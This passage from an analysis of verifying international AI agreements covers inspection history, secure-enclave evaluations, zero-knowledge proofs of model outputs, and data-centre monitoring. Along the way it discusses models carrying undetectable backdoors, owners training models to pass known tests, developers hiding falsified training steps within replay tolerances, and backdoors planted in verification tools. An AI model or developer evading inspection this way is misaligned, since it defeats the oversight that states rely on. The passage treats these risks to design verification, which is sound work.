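How much uncertainty a state will accept is also a political decision. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

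Daley proposes *filterability* as a partial remedy, meaning that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. The INF sensor did something like this for missiles. Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

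Physicists are developing a similar filter for warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an apparatus that compares a warhead with a "golden copy" that inspectors already accepted as genuine. A mask whose composition the inspectors don't know acts like a key, disguising the measurements so that they can tell whether the two objects match but can't work out the design. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no physical signature comparable to neutrons, so a filter for AI would have to work on the computation.

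### Three ways to inspect a model

An inspector could receive the model's weights, test the model inside a sealed facility, or rely on a cryptographic proof of how it answered.

| Method | What the inspector receives | What the inspector must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weights handed over | A complete working copy | That nothing in the copy is hidden |
| Sealed facility | Answers or a score | The chip's maker, the host and the software |
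| Cryptographic proof | Answers or a score, with proof of which model gave them | Mathematical assumptions |

With all three methods, the inspector also needs evidence that the state really uses the model it presented.

Handing over the weights allows the most thorough testing but can't be undone. The rival gains a valuable AI system and can calculate attacks, test disguises in private and remove safeguards by fine-tuning. Even with the weights, it may be unable to detect a backdoor, because the developer may have planted one that no efficient test can find.

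A sealed facility keeps the weights away from the inspector and the tests away from the owner. The tests need protection too, because an owner who knew them could train the model to pass. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used a *secure enclave*, a processor that encrypts its own memory so that even the company running the computer can't read it. The procedure works roughly as follows:

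1. The chip's maker builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise its signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a *hash* of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs it.
3. The owner and the inspector each compare the hash with the software they agreed to.
4. The owner sends the weights and the inspector sends the tests, both encrypted.
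5. The enclave runs the tests after both sides approve the code, and releases only the agreed result.

Both sides may want to keep some of their code secret. Each can black out parts of it, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Google, the auditing non-profit AVERI and others tried this in 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. They tested it with safety prompts that no model had processed before. The model fitted on a single Nvidia chip, and Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia's measurements, put the extra computing at under 5 percent. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

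The pilot depended on trust that rival states wouldn't have. Google couldn't rewrite all the model's code using public functions, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Google's own services also checked the chip's signature, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash. Even without these gaps, an enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chip's maker don't collude, according to Trask and colleagues. China probably wouldn't accept that assumption about two American companies.

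A neutral third party could run the facility instead, but the CIA infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, which were also supposed to be neutral.

Test results can also help an attacker. An inspector who sees every answer has black-box access to the model, and most of the successful attacks on language-model defences needed only that. The owner would do better to limit the number of tests and release only a score.

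### Proving an answer without showing the weights

In the cryptographic method, the owner publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that reveals nothing useful about them but fits only one set of weights. The inspector then chooses the tests. The owner runs them and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced the answers. The owner must commit before seeing the tests, because otherwise it could commit to a model trained to pass them.

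A toy model that computes 3a + 2b + 1 shows how such a proof can work. Suppose the owner wants to keep the numbers 3, 2 and 1 secret. The two sides agree on two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. For each secret number w, the owner picks a random number r and publishes the point C = wP + rQ. The inspector can't recover w from C, since every possible w fits some r.

The inspector asks for the answer when a = 2 and b = 5. The owner replies that it is 17 and also sends the number 2r₁ + 5r₂ + r₃. The inspector then checks that

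2C₁ + 5C₂ + C₃ = 17P + (2r₁ + 5r₂ + r₃)Q

This holds because 2 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 1 = 17. To make any other answer pass, the owner would need to know a number d such that P = dQ, which was also the secret behind the Dual_EC_DRBG generator. The two sides must therefore choose P and Q in a way that keeps the owner from knowing d. The inspector learns only that the committed model outputs 17, and nothing else about its three numbers.

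Three well-chosen questions would still reveal all three numbers. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the answers, but it doesn't hide what the answers themselves reveal. To limit that, the owner could commit to the answers too and prove only that the model passed, say, 990 of 1,000 tests.

Real networks also multiply secret numbers together and apply steps that aren't simple sums, so they need much longer proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's answer one layer at a time, with a commitment at each boundary to show that each layer's output is the next layer's input. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that committed weights reach a stated score on a public set of tests. The owner can't substitute other weights or change the declared architecture, and the auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

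A rival who inspected a model this way would know its architecture and score but not its weights, so the rival couldn't calculate gradients, fine-tune the model or test a disguise on a private copy. Attackers who had the weights of defended image classifiers raised error rates by 17 or 18 percentage points more than attackers who didn't. Access to the weights seems to matter less for attacks on language models, since gradients are a poor guide to changing text.

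The main obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each piece of a word does roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce it, and the proof has to account for all of them. *NanoZK* does its arithmetic with numbers about 255 bits long, while AI chips typically use 16 bits or fewer. Proving a whole training run takes even more computation, because training processes vast amounts of text and changes the weights at every step. *OVIG* (2026) concludes that such proofs remain computationally demanding and difficult to use at scale for training large models. Proving a few hundred answers takes much less, so inspections may become practical well before proofs of training do.

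### What the chosen tests can't settle

A proof that a model passed its tests doesn't guarantee that it will pass on other inputs. If an inspector draws 10,000 tests at random and the model passes them all, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar cases. A system that handles a million such cases could still fail about 300 times. The estimate doesn't apply to inputs that an enemy chooses, or to a backdoor with a secret trigger. Inspectors can't try every input either, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can receive about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 pieces.

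*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes between proving that a model can disclose a secret, which takes only one bad prompt, and certifying that it won't, which requires covering every prompt in a stated set. An inspector's tests can likewise prove that a model breaks an agreement, but not that it never will.

Some agreements don't require a claim about how the model behaves on every input. If the two states agreed that a system must ask a person before firing, ordinary software could enforce the rule whatever the model recommended, as CaMeL's interpreter enforces its policies. The owner could publish that software without revealing the model. The inspector would then need hardware evidence that the real system runs it.

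### Watching the data centre

Inspectors can already use less demanding methods to check how a state uses its chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, proposes devices that record the traffic entering and leaving AI servers. An auditing system would then rerun samples of the declared work to see whether they match the records. Both sides could cross-check the calculations, so neither would have to trust a chip that the other made. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace this recomputation if they became practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a similar way to record a cluster's traffic as evidence of what it computed.

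Sampling lets an auditor check a training run without repeating all of it. If a developer falsified 5 percent of the steps and the auditor repeated 60 chosen at random, the auditor would have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of choosing at least one false step. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional replays with quick tests of the model's behavior during training. They tried their method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, which are small by current standards, and report little extra work for the trainer. Replays rarely match exactly, because large clusters perform their arithmetic in slightly varying ways, so *OVIG* allows for small differences. An auditor has to set this allowance carefully, since a dishonest developer could try to keep false steps within it.

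To repeat a training step, an auditor needs the data and the model's weights at that step. Attackers who had such intermediate weights defeated two language-model defences far more often than those who had only the finished model. The recomputation therefore has to take place in a sealed environment.

Inspectors could also measure electricity use, which reveals much less. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone put only a loose limit on hidden work. Inspectors can tighten the limit by repeating the declared work on their own hardware. They still can't measure how much energy the hidden work uses, because the cheater chooses how to do it.

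These methods all check whether a declaration is accurate, but a treaty also needs evidence that the declaration is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes this distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks both for nuclear material. Chips that record their own use, for example, cannot reveal data centres that don't contain them, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges. To find secret sites, states would probably rely on satellites and spies, as they did for battleships and missile silos. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that such methods could detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a leading AI chip from 2022. That figure comes from a single analysis, which leaves open how well a state could conceal a site.

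A state can limit what inspectors accidentally see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military sites and other computing. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this would raise τ_max, because inspectors would learn less that is useful in a war.

### The case against agreements

Some critics oppose inspection in principle. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would cheat while American courts made American companies comply. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with online fraud with no change that they could see. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its rivals advanced chips, software and expertise.

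Dodge and Hochberg's point about uses is convincing, and it counts against any treaty that tries to ban particular uses of a general-purpose model. It is a weaker argument against requiring advance notice of large training runs, because those runs need equipment that inspectors can find. Dodge and Hochberg say computing power isn't open to inspection, but they also want strict controls on chips already in circulation, which would require tracking them. They also cite independent estimates that the West's control over key inputs, such as chip-making tools, has a half-life of five to ten years, so their policy would weaken over time.

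Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. Coe and Vaynman report, however, that Britain and France both thought the intrusive supervision of Germany worked while it lasted. As Dodge and Hochberg say, the other powers knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond, which better inspection can't solve. An open state can also have more reason to want inspections than a closed one, because the closed state can learn much about it without them. This is why the United States was keener on inspections than the Soviet Union.

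Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, see more promise in joint work but warn of its risks. Inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware, the hardware's vulnerabilities and the site's security systems. A state that helped to design the verification tools could plant a backdoor in them and later pretend to comply. They suggest developing the tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. They still consider verification research one of the safer areas for rivals to work on together, partly because verification mostly confirms what the owner already knows.

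Bucknall and colleagues note that mathematical analysis of a system can uncover properties its developers didn't know about. They treat this as a risk because the rival might benefit, but the owner benefits too. Amateurs and professionals used the Go program KataGo for years before an opponent trained to beat it found its weakness, and only then could its developers start to fix the weakness. A rival state would examine a system rigorously and bring its own ideas about how to fool it.

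The inspected side may also have less to lose than its officials claim. In the 1980s, the Soviet leadership decided that the military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. That change of mind helped make the INF Treaty possible.

An owner gains from a rival's tests only by learning which ones its model failed, but a rival that found a serious weakness would rather keep it secret. The two sides could agree that the sealed facility will send every failed test to the owner. The rival would then have to write new tests for the next visit, and the owner would have time to repair the model before the rival could use what it had learned. If the rival received only the number of failures, the owner would learn more about the model's weaknesses than the rival did.
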